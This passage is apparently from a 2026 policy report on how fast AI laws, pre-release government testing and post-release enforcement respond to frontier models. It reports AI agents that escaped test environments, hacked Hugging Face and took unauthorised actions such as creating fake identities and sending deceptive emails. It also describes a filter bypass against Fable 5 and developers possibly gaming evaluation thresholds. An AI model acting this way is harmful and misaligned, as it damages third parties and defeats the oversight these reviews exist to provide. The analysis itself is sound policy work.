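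SB 53 took a year to make, then applied without another vote to frontier models released in 2026. These included five Opus models, assuming all five exceed the law's computing threshold.

A more useful measure is the number of models released while a missing rule could have made a difference. Anthropic released six Opus models in the year when the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models applied but the Commission couldn't impose fines. Six is an upper limit, because the threat of a fine would have changed something only if Anthropic was neglecting a duty.

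### What goes out of date

The numbers in AI laws go out of date fastest, and lawmakers who save time by copying an earlier law also copy its old numbers. California and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces this figure to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Illinois will still be using it when audits begin in 2028, unless lawmakers change it.

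A fixed compute threshold can become too broad as cheaper chips let more developers cross it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models have exceeded 10^26 operations so far, but gives projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The states limit this problem by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

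The same threshold can also become too narrow, because better methods achieve as much with less computing. Suppose a given level of ability needs a third as much computing each year as the year before. A model that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, far below the threshold. The threshold would still catch the most advanced models, which use more computing than their predecessors, but it would miss a smaller developer's model with abilities that had worried lawmakers in 2023. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

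SB 53 accounts for the shift toward post-training in AI development. Its threshold counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't stay below it by moving work to post-training. It doesn't count the computing used for running the model once it is in use, which has also contributed to recent gains.

An old threshold matters less if a regulator can change it without a new law. The European Commission can do this with the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The vetoed SB 1047 might have been more flexible, because committee amendments would have let a state body update the definition itself from 2027, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB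 1047*. New York gives its Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Lists of uses and risks also go out of date. The AI Act bans certain practices, and two years after adopting it the EU had to add two more: generating realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and generating child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added these bans, refers to "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption. The bans applied from 2 December 2026. A developer that didn't intend its system to generate such images, but could reasonably foresee that it would, needs safeguards that match the state of the art, so what counts as adequate can change without another amendment.

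The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by purpose, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. The biggest gap in its list was general-purpose models, which didn't fit because they could help with all of these. The slow procedure helped, because the EU was still negotiating the text when ChatGPT appeared. If the EU had adopted the draft in 2022, it would have needed a major amendment almost immediately.

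### Duties that apply to each new model

Other parts of these laws apply to new models without being updated. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

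A law like this would have affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose model card came weeks late. California defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, so Google's "experimental" label would not have exempted it. OpenAI also could not have exempted GPT-4.1 by saying it was not a frontier model, because the law now defines frontier models by a computing threshold. But a developer still has some discretion, since its own framework describes how it decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report.

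Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. They must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries are due at regular intervals rather than at each release, so they cover models that the public has never used.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. California and Illinois shorten this to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The laws are less clear about what counts as an incident. The definition includes deaths and injuries from the theft or loss of control of a model, and any harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to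 get around monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody was reported hurt, so the case might qualify only as deception, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did.

Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The auditor can see unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has complied with the law. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. At the recent average of 57 days between Opus models, each audit would cover about six models. The audit would not delay any release, but it could find a problem with a model many months after its launch.

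These laws last partly because they leave so much to the companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards for a developer's safety framework. A developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a framework lets a company relax its precautions when a rival does, as OpenAI's did, the company can use that clause without breaking its own rules. The penalties are also modest. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the developer's revenue.

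A lasting rule can be stricter than this. New York's original bill would have forbidden a developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). New models would not make that wording obsolete. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it closer to California's law. Her objection has some merit, because a company can't easily tell in advance which risks a court will find unreasonable. A more specific rule would be easier to follow but would become outdated sooner.

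### The EU's missing standards

The EU's longest delay applies to high-risk systems and has little to do with frontier models. The AI Act defines high-risk systems mainly by their use, for instance in recruitment, education, policing or medical devices. Their developers were supposed to comply from August 2026, or from August 2027 if the AI was part of a regulated product. The EU has postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12.

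The duties were postponed mainly because companies didn't yet have the technical standards setting out how to comply. The Act sets broad requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and European standards bodies turn them into procedures that companies can follow. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the postponement as partly a way to ensure that the standards are ready before the duties apply. According to the amending regulation, another reason was that some member states were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies.

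These explanations are plausible but may be incomplete. Agence Europe reported that some AI companies had heavily criticised the Act in the weeks before its general-purpose duties began, so lobbying may also have contributed. Either way, the law's text was finished on time but the documents and offices it depended on were not ready, so writing the Act faster would not have solved the problem.

The postponement shows how quickly the EU can legislate when a deadline is close. The European Commission published its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. That took eight months, compared with 38 for the original Act, although changing dates is easier than writing a new law. A dispute over products that already have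 their own EU safety rules delayed a deal expected in April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The delay also exempts more products, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin generally don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. Companies that update their systems often will lose this exemption sooner.

Fast releases also bring general-purpose models under the law sooner. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after that date, so the duties applied to it from its first day. Developers retire models so quickly that few people will still be using the older ones in 2027.

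### Where the time goes

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act about three months after it was introduced. Governor Hochul then took six months to sign it, because New York's procedure gave her until the end of the year, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendments she had negotiated took another three months, and companies got nine months to prepare. None of these steps would have been shorter if AI developers had released fewer models.

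About 40% of the EU's 63 months were a deliberate phase-in after the AI Act's adoption. Phase-ins give companies time to comply and agencies time to hire staff. California's three months suggest that they could be shorter, but companies would have less time to set up procedures. Illinois allows almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits, perhaps because few auditors yet know how to examine a frontier developer.

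California took about a year longer to pass a frontier AI law because of a disagreement over what the state should demand of AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by where people used them. He then set up a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. The later bill, SB 53, kept a size threshold but mainly requires developers to disclose how they handle risks. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter version. Lawmakers would have had to settle what to demand of companies however fast AI was developing.

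Lobbying can speed up a law as well as delay it. According to Schweikert, Illinois lawmakers acted "at the urging of industry lobbyists", who wanted similar rules in several large states to serve as a national standard. Developers that have to comply in California anyway gain little from fighting a near-copy elsewhere, and they may prefer it to a different set of rules. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market.

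AI companies disagree about federal regulation. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that the head of Google DeepMind proposed an industry body that would regulate its own members, and that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

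Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the problem began long before the current AI race. Congress never properly regulated data collection, cloud computing or online search, they say, so the government now governs AI with laws written for other purposes, such as export controls. They call the accumulated shortcuts "regulatory debt". This helps explain why a comprehensive federal law would take a long time, but it doesn't explain as well why Congress hasn't passed a narrow one, since California passed one in nine months despite the same gaps in federal law.

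Among these cases, the EU's rules for general-purpose models are the clearest example of AI progress making a law slower to write. Because of ChatGPT, negotiators had to add a chapter that nobody had planned in 2021. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy were still arguing that developers of these models should regulate themselves, partly to help European companies compete. The EU reached a political agreement the following month, so the dispute probably delayed the law by months rather than years.

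## Whether governments can test each model before release

Testing a model takes far less time than passing a law, but a government has to do it again for every new model. In the US, Britain and the EU, developers don't need official approval to release a frontier model. Government testing before release therefore depends mostly on whether developers consent and how much work a few small offices can manage.

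### How a government test works

A test begins when a developer tells the government about an upcoming model and offers access to it. Under Executive Order 14409, officials first have to decide whether it is a covered frontier model. They can hardly do that without some access to the model, so some testing has to come before the review.

The developer then has to provide a version worth testing. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. (CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, in the Commerce Department.) Evaluators can then measure what a model can do, not just what it refuses to do. But this version is more dangerous than the one the public will get, so the government needs somewhere safe to run it.

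In July 2026, UK AISI gave two models internet access for cybersecurity tests and switched off some of their safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. UK AISI is now building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring, which adds work to each test.

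CAISI concentrates on risks it can demonstrate, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Experts from other parts of the government can take part through a joint taskforce. Testing takes skilled labour. One reason, according to IFP, a Washington think tank, is that evaluators have to comb through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check the results.

The results go to the developer and to other agencies. If the results are bad, the developer can repair the model, restrict it, delay it or release it anyway. NIST says its agreements support "voluntary product improvements", and the executive order rules out mandatory licensing, so officials who want to stop a release need another power. In June, the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5. CAISI seems to have tested the company's model days earlier, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we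 need* reports that CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision.

### Who does the testing

CAISI became CAISSI after an order of 29 September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. Most documents about the centre's tests use the old abbreviation. It still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations.

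On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements covered five developers in total, but not Meta, which had returned to the frontier in April.

CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since the first agreements in August 2024. But the total appears to include tests done after release, and one model may account for several evaluations, so it doesn't show how many models CAISI tested before release.

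CAISI's budget is small. Congress allotted it up to $10 million for the 2026 budget year, and IFP counts another $5 million as that year's share of a government loan. The administration's request for 2027 was $27 million according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, or $28 million according to a later presentation, Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed a $100 million amendment in July but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

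| CAISI budget | Per year |
|---|---|
| Congress's allotment for 2026 | $10 million |
| The same, with the loan | $15 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited centre | $26 million |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27–28 million |
| IFP's estimate for a centre that can do all its assigned tasks | $84 million |
| Withdrawn House amendment | $100 million |

The budget submission lists 93 positions for all of NIST's work on AI but doesn't include the number of people who work at CAISI. It requests 34 more positions to expand CAISI, including five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. Most of the new positions would pay about $144,000 or $169,000 a year. IFP thinks CAISI will have to pay above the normal federal pay scale to compete with AI companies for senior researchers. NIST says employees must also be US citizens and work in person.

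NIST aims to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money, or four without it. The seven developers Segreto studied were releasing flagship models at a rate of 46 a year in 2026, so even eight reports would cover only about one in six. CAISI can test more models than it writes about, but outsiders can't judge the unpublished tests.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, says that CAISI has since stopped publishing its research altogether and has no permanent leader. One director lasted days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

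The same story says CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, which implies that UK AISI has roughly $80 million. By December 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 models in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But it had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. UK AISI relies on developers to grant access voluntarily, so a larger budget doesn't necessarily give it more time with a model.

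The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers but a smaller role before release. The Commission said in 2025 that the office employed more than 125 people. Many of them work on other matters, such as promoting AI, so Parekh's figure of about 40 for the safety unit better reflects the office's testing capacity. The office also planned to spend about €9 million on outside contractors for technical work on the most serious risks. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice normally send the office a report on a new model's risks by the time they release the model, but they don't have to wait for the office's verdict.

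### The unpublished American framework

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to work out how its voluntary review would work. On 4 August, the White House presented the framework to companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Those present agreed to it, according to Nolan, but the government has not published a list of participants. The NSA's deputy director spoke later that month but did not say which companies were taking part, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

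The White House has not published the framework either. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters still unclear, such as which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments.

Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. According to Nolan, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers submit a version as close to launch-ready as possible, and officials from several agencies have up to 30 days to examine it. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's employees can make only limited use of it.

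That last rule would reduce the danger from models used inside companies, which tests just before release miss. It would also make the review a greater burden on developers, because work on the next model may slow down if researchers can't use their best model for a month.

Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, even though review before release matters most for them because nobody can recall them afterwards. One defence of the exemption is that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, so officials will usually have seen similar abilities already. But a closed model's developer can keep filters on it and ban abusive users, while anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Nolan reports that some developers of open-weight models also dislike the exemption, because customers may prefer a closed model that looks government-approved.

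Critics with different views on regulation object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally favours light regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" made in secret. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to run the reviews in public.

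The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, but acknowledges that this would take extra time.

Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, found it unclear why the administration had chosen secrecy. The best argument for secrecy is that a developer that knew the exact questions and the passing score could train a model to score just below the threshold and avoid review. Published tests of hacking ability might also help hackers. These risks justify hiding the questions and perhaps the thresholds, but not the time limit, the list of participants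 or the treatment of open-weight models, especially as the companies with the most to gain from gaming the rules have already had a briefing on them.

### How long real reviews have taken

CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release on 16 June, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It published the assessment nine days later. CAISI found that the model's hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

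Twenty-two days would fit within the American window. But this model was publicly available to download, so CAISI didn't have to negotiate access, wait for a developer's answers, or check any repairs. A review before release involves all three steps, although the developer's help could speed it up.

There is less evidence on reviews before release. UK AISI's disclosed access to three Claude models lasted from three working days to eight days. Google said in July that it had given the US government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release, and the government worked with OpenAI before the general release of GPT-5.6. Forlini does not say how long either review lasted. No public record shows whether an American review has ever used the full 30 days, or whether officials found that they needed more.

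### How many reviews run at once

Even if 30 days is enough for one model, an agency may have several to examine at the same time. On average, the number of reviews under way equals the rate at which models arrive multiplied by the time each review takes. If one covered model arrives every 11 days, or about 33 a year, and each review takes 30 days, the agency would have about 2.7 reviews (30 ÷ 11) under way at once. The 11-day gap is somewhat longer than the eight-day gap that Segreto found among seven developers, but two of those developers are Chinese and unlikely to submit models to the NSA.

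The table starts from the same 33 releases a year and varies how many of them the rules cover.

| Share covered | Models reviewed per year | Models not reviewed | Under way with 14-day reviews | With 30-day reviews | With 90-day reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33 | 0 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| 75% | 25 | 8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| 25% | 8 | 25 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

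A workload of 2.7 reviews looks manageable. IFP's fully equipped centre would spend $13.7 million a year on evaluations and monitoring AI, enough for about 39 technical staff at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each. That would be about 14 people per review, though some would be studying foreign AI instead. But CAISI's 2026 budget of $15 million also has to pay for all its other work.

The review workload would also exceed the average at times. If models arrived at random, five or more would be under review about 14% of the time. In practice, launches cluster, as they did in September. An agency staffed for the average would be short of people when several frontier models arrived together.

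If developers had to wait for a decision, a queue would form. An agency with two teams, each taking 30 days per model, could finish about 24 reviews a year, so with 33 models arriving a year the backlog would grow by nine annually. Under the American framework, the review window closes after 30 days whether or not the work is complete, so no queue forms but each model gets less attention. The same two teams could give each of the 33 models only 22 days of one team's time. Release dates would be the same as with a well-staffed agency, so outsiders might not notice the shortage.

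The easiest way to reduce the workload is to narrow the definition of a covered model. Covering a quarter of releases cuts the average to 0.7 reviews at once by leaving 25 models a year unreviewed. This may be sensible if those 25 are minor updates, but that is hard to know in advance because the evidence comes from tests, often the developer's own.

Small updates can also add up. Suppose officials reviewed an Opus model only if its Epoch AI score rose by at least 5 points over the previous release. They would have examined Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but none of the next three, which gained 1.0, 1.8 and 3.9 points. Those three gained 6.7 points in total, more than either of the models that qualified. Officials could catch such gradual gains by comparing each new model with the last one they reviewed. This would mean more reviews than under the first rule, but far fewer than reviewing every release.

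### What deadlines did to drug reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been reviewing products to deadlines for much longer. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees and the FDA aims to decide on most applications within a fixed time, at first six months for priority drugs and 12 months for the rest. Reviews became much faster. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two medical researchers, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, later studied whether the deadlines had affected the quality of the decisions.

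Their 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals had bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 27.8.

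FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study had misclassified some drugs, and that the link weakened once they corrected the errors. Carpenter and his co-authors defended their main conclusion. The original figures remain in doubt because there were so few withdrawals that reclassifying a handful of drugs can change the result a lot.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which Carpenter wrote with three other co-authors in 2012, again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved just before them had more safety problems. This time the count included safety alerts as well as withdrawals and severe warnings. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the pattern may arise because deadlines cut short the discussion late in a review.

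Another possible explanation is that reviewers approve the easy drugs early, so those left near the deadline are riskier however carefully anyone examines them. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, found that approvals also surge in December, at the ends of months and before holidays, and that drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects. These dates have little to do with how hard a drug is to assess, so difficulty is less likely to be the full explanation.

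This suggests that officials may settle for less certainty when a deadline is near, though it doesn't show that deadlines do more harm than good, since patients also benefit from getting effective drugs sooner. The American AI framework puts less pressure on officials in one respect, because they don't have to approve anything. But it is also more lenient, since the FDA can refuse a drug if the evidence is incomplete, while an AI developer can release its model on day 31 even if the tests are unfinished.

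The FDA can also extend its deadline, usually by three months, if a company makes a major change to its application late in the review. An AI review needs a similar rule, because developers sometimes replace a model partway through testing, as OpenAI did during METR's two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If a developer did this on day 25, officials would have five days left to repeat their work. The request for nearly launch-ready models makes a late replacement less likely, but none of the leaked details mention an extension.

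The drug system also has a source of funding that grows with its workload. In the 2025 budget year, a company paid the FDA about $4.3 million to review one new drug application with clinical data. CAISI's entire allotment for 2026 would have covered little more than two of those fees. AI developers pay no such fee for a government review of a model, and CAISI's budget stays the same whether they submit five models a year or 50.

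## How quickly governments act once a model is out

Tests before release miss some dangers, so governments also need ways to deal with models already in use. Officials take time to act after a release or an incident, and their action takes more time to produce a result, such as a repaired model or a fine. In June 2026, the US government restricted a model three days after its launch and lifted the restriction 18 days later, but other cases have taken months.

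### Three days to a shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. A few trusted organisations also got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21pm Washington time that Friday, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, in the US or abroad. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

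The government was worried about the filters that are supposed to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around them that got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Before the launch, Anthropic, government testers and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking these filters. Amazon's method still became known within three days of the launch, which is a good argument for governments keeping some power to act after release.

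The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor weaknesses that were already known. When it tested other models, several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same weaknesses.

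Accounts also differ on the phone calls before the letter. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, one source says the company brushed off the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic says the company never refused to fix anything, and that in the first call the government gave no details and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. If Anthropic is right that other models could do the same things, removing Fable 5 protected very few people, however quickly the government acted.

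In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models but objected to how it had done so. The company wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It argued that no developer could release anything if a single narrow way around a model's filters justified a recall. This objection is strong if every model has such gaps, as Anthropic believes, but it doesn't settle how large a gap must be to justify a recall.

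### How the order could work so fast

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces American export controls. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular export now needs a licence. Rozenshtein explains that the requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would normally need. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other departments don't have to sign off on the letters.

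It is less clear that export law covers using a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country. The more basic problem is that exporting technology means sending or releasing it. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sees its answers but never its code or parameters, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

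The government could argue that access might amount to a slow release of the technology, because foreign companies could use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities. Rozenshtein also suggests that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they help someone develop hacking tools, and he considers the legal authority plausible overall. But the letter restricted the models themselves, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

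### What changed in 18 days

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then go to Opus 4.8. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", even though the weakness of the old ones was the reason for the order.

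On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick's letter said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. The government therefore got a repair to Fable 5 and influence over models that Anthropic hadn't released yet.

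### A request instead of an order

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave about 20 partners access on 26 June, and Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the partners got it.

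Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official rejected the term, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions were up to the companies. Legally this may be true, but a voluntary request is hard to refuse when the government has shown it can force a model offline. It had done this to the best model of OpenAI's main rival shortly before OpenAI received the request. When a member of Congress later asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

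The request disrupted customers much less than the order did. OpenAI's customers waited two weeks for a new product, while Anthropic's lost one they were already using. Both companies had shown the government their models before launch, so early contact alone doesn't explain the difference.

Neither company wanted to repeat the experience. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of access process shouldn't become the "long-term default" and that it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Predictable rules would help both companies, because they can plan for a 30-day review but not for an unexpected letter on a Friday evening. The government presented its voluntary review framework in August.

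### Italy and two chatbots

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used emergency powers to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The order came four months after ChatGPT's release, but only ten days after a bug exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages.

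OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the Garante, the country's data protection authority, issued an order against it in March 2023. In April the Garante published a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after 29 days. By then it had added clearer privacy information, a form for people who didn't want it to train models on their data, and a question about users' ages. The investigation took much longer. The Garante announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, almost 21 months after the order. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

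The Garante moved faster against DeepSeek, whose R1 model came out on 20 January 2025. On 28 January, the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the next day. The company told the Garante that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation.

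This order achieved less than the one against OpenAI. OpenAI wanted to do business in Italy, so the Garante could offer it terms for returning, while DeepSeek disputed that the authority had any power over it. R1 was also open-weight, so Italians could still run it on their own computers. Those copies hardly matter to a privacy regulator, because they needn't send any data to DeepSeek, but they would matter a great deal if the model's abilities were the danger.

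### The slower cases

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI announced one of these hacks, of Hugging Face, on 21 July. The first official responses were quick but informal. By 31 July, the European Commission was in talks with both companies, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A coalition of American states led by Iowa told OpenAI to preserve documents and warned of sanctions if it didn't, according to Forkast.

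California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit uses the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than its frontier AI law. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay a penalty of $2,500 for each one.

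Investigators gathered evidence in the four months before the lawsuit. According to the complaint, OpenAI told them about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also says it has strengthened its safeguards since the incident. A court will have to decide what OpenAI should have foreseen, which is harder than deciding whether to switch a model off.

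The European Commission has moved more slowly. Its enforcement powers took effect 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. In early September, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the first formal requests for information without naming the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). By mid-October, Constantin (2026) had reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such requests. The two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient.

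On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Once an investigation opens, a regulation that took effect in August requires the Commission to follow set procedures before it can impose a fine, including rules on the company's written response to preliminary findings and its access to the case file. These steps take time, but they give a company some of what Anthropic said it lacked in June.

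### Does EU law reach a test?

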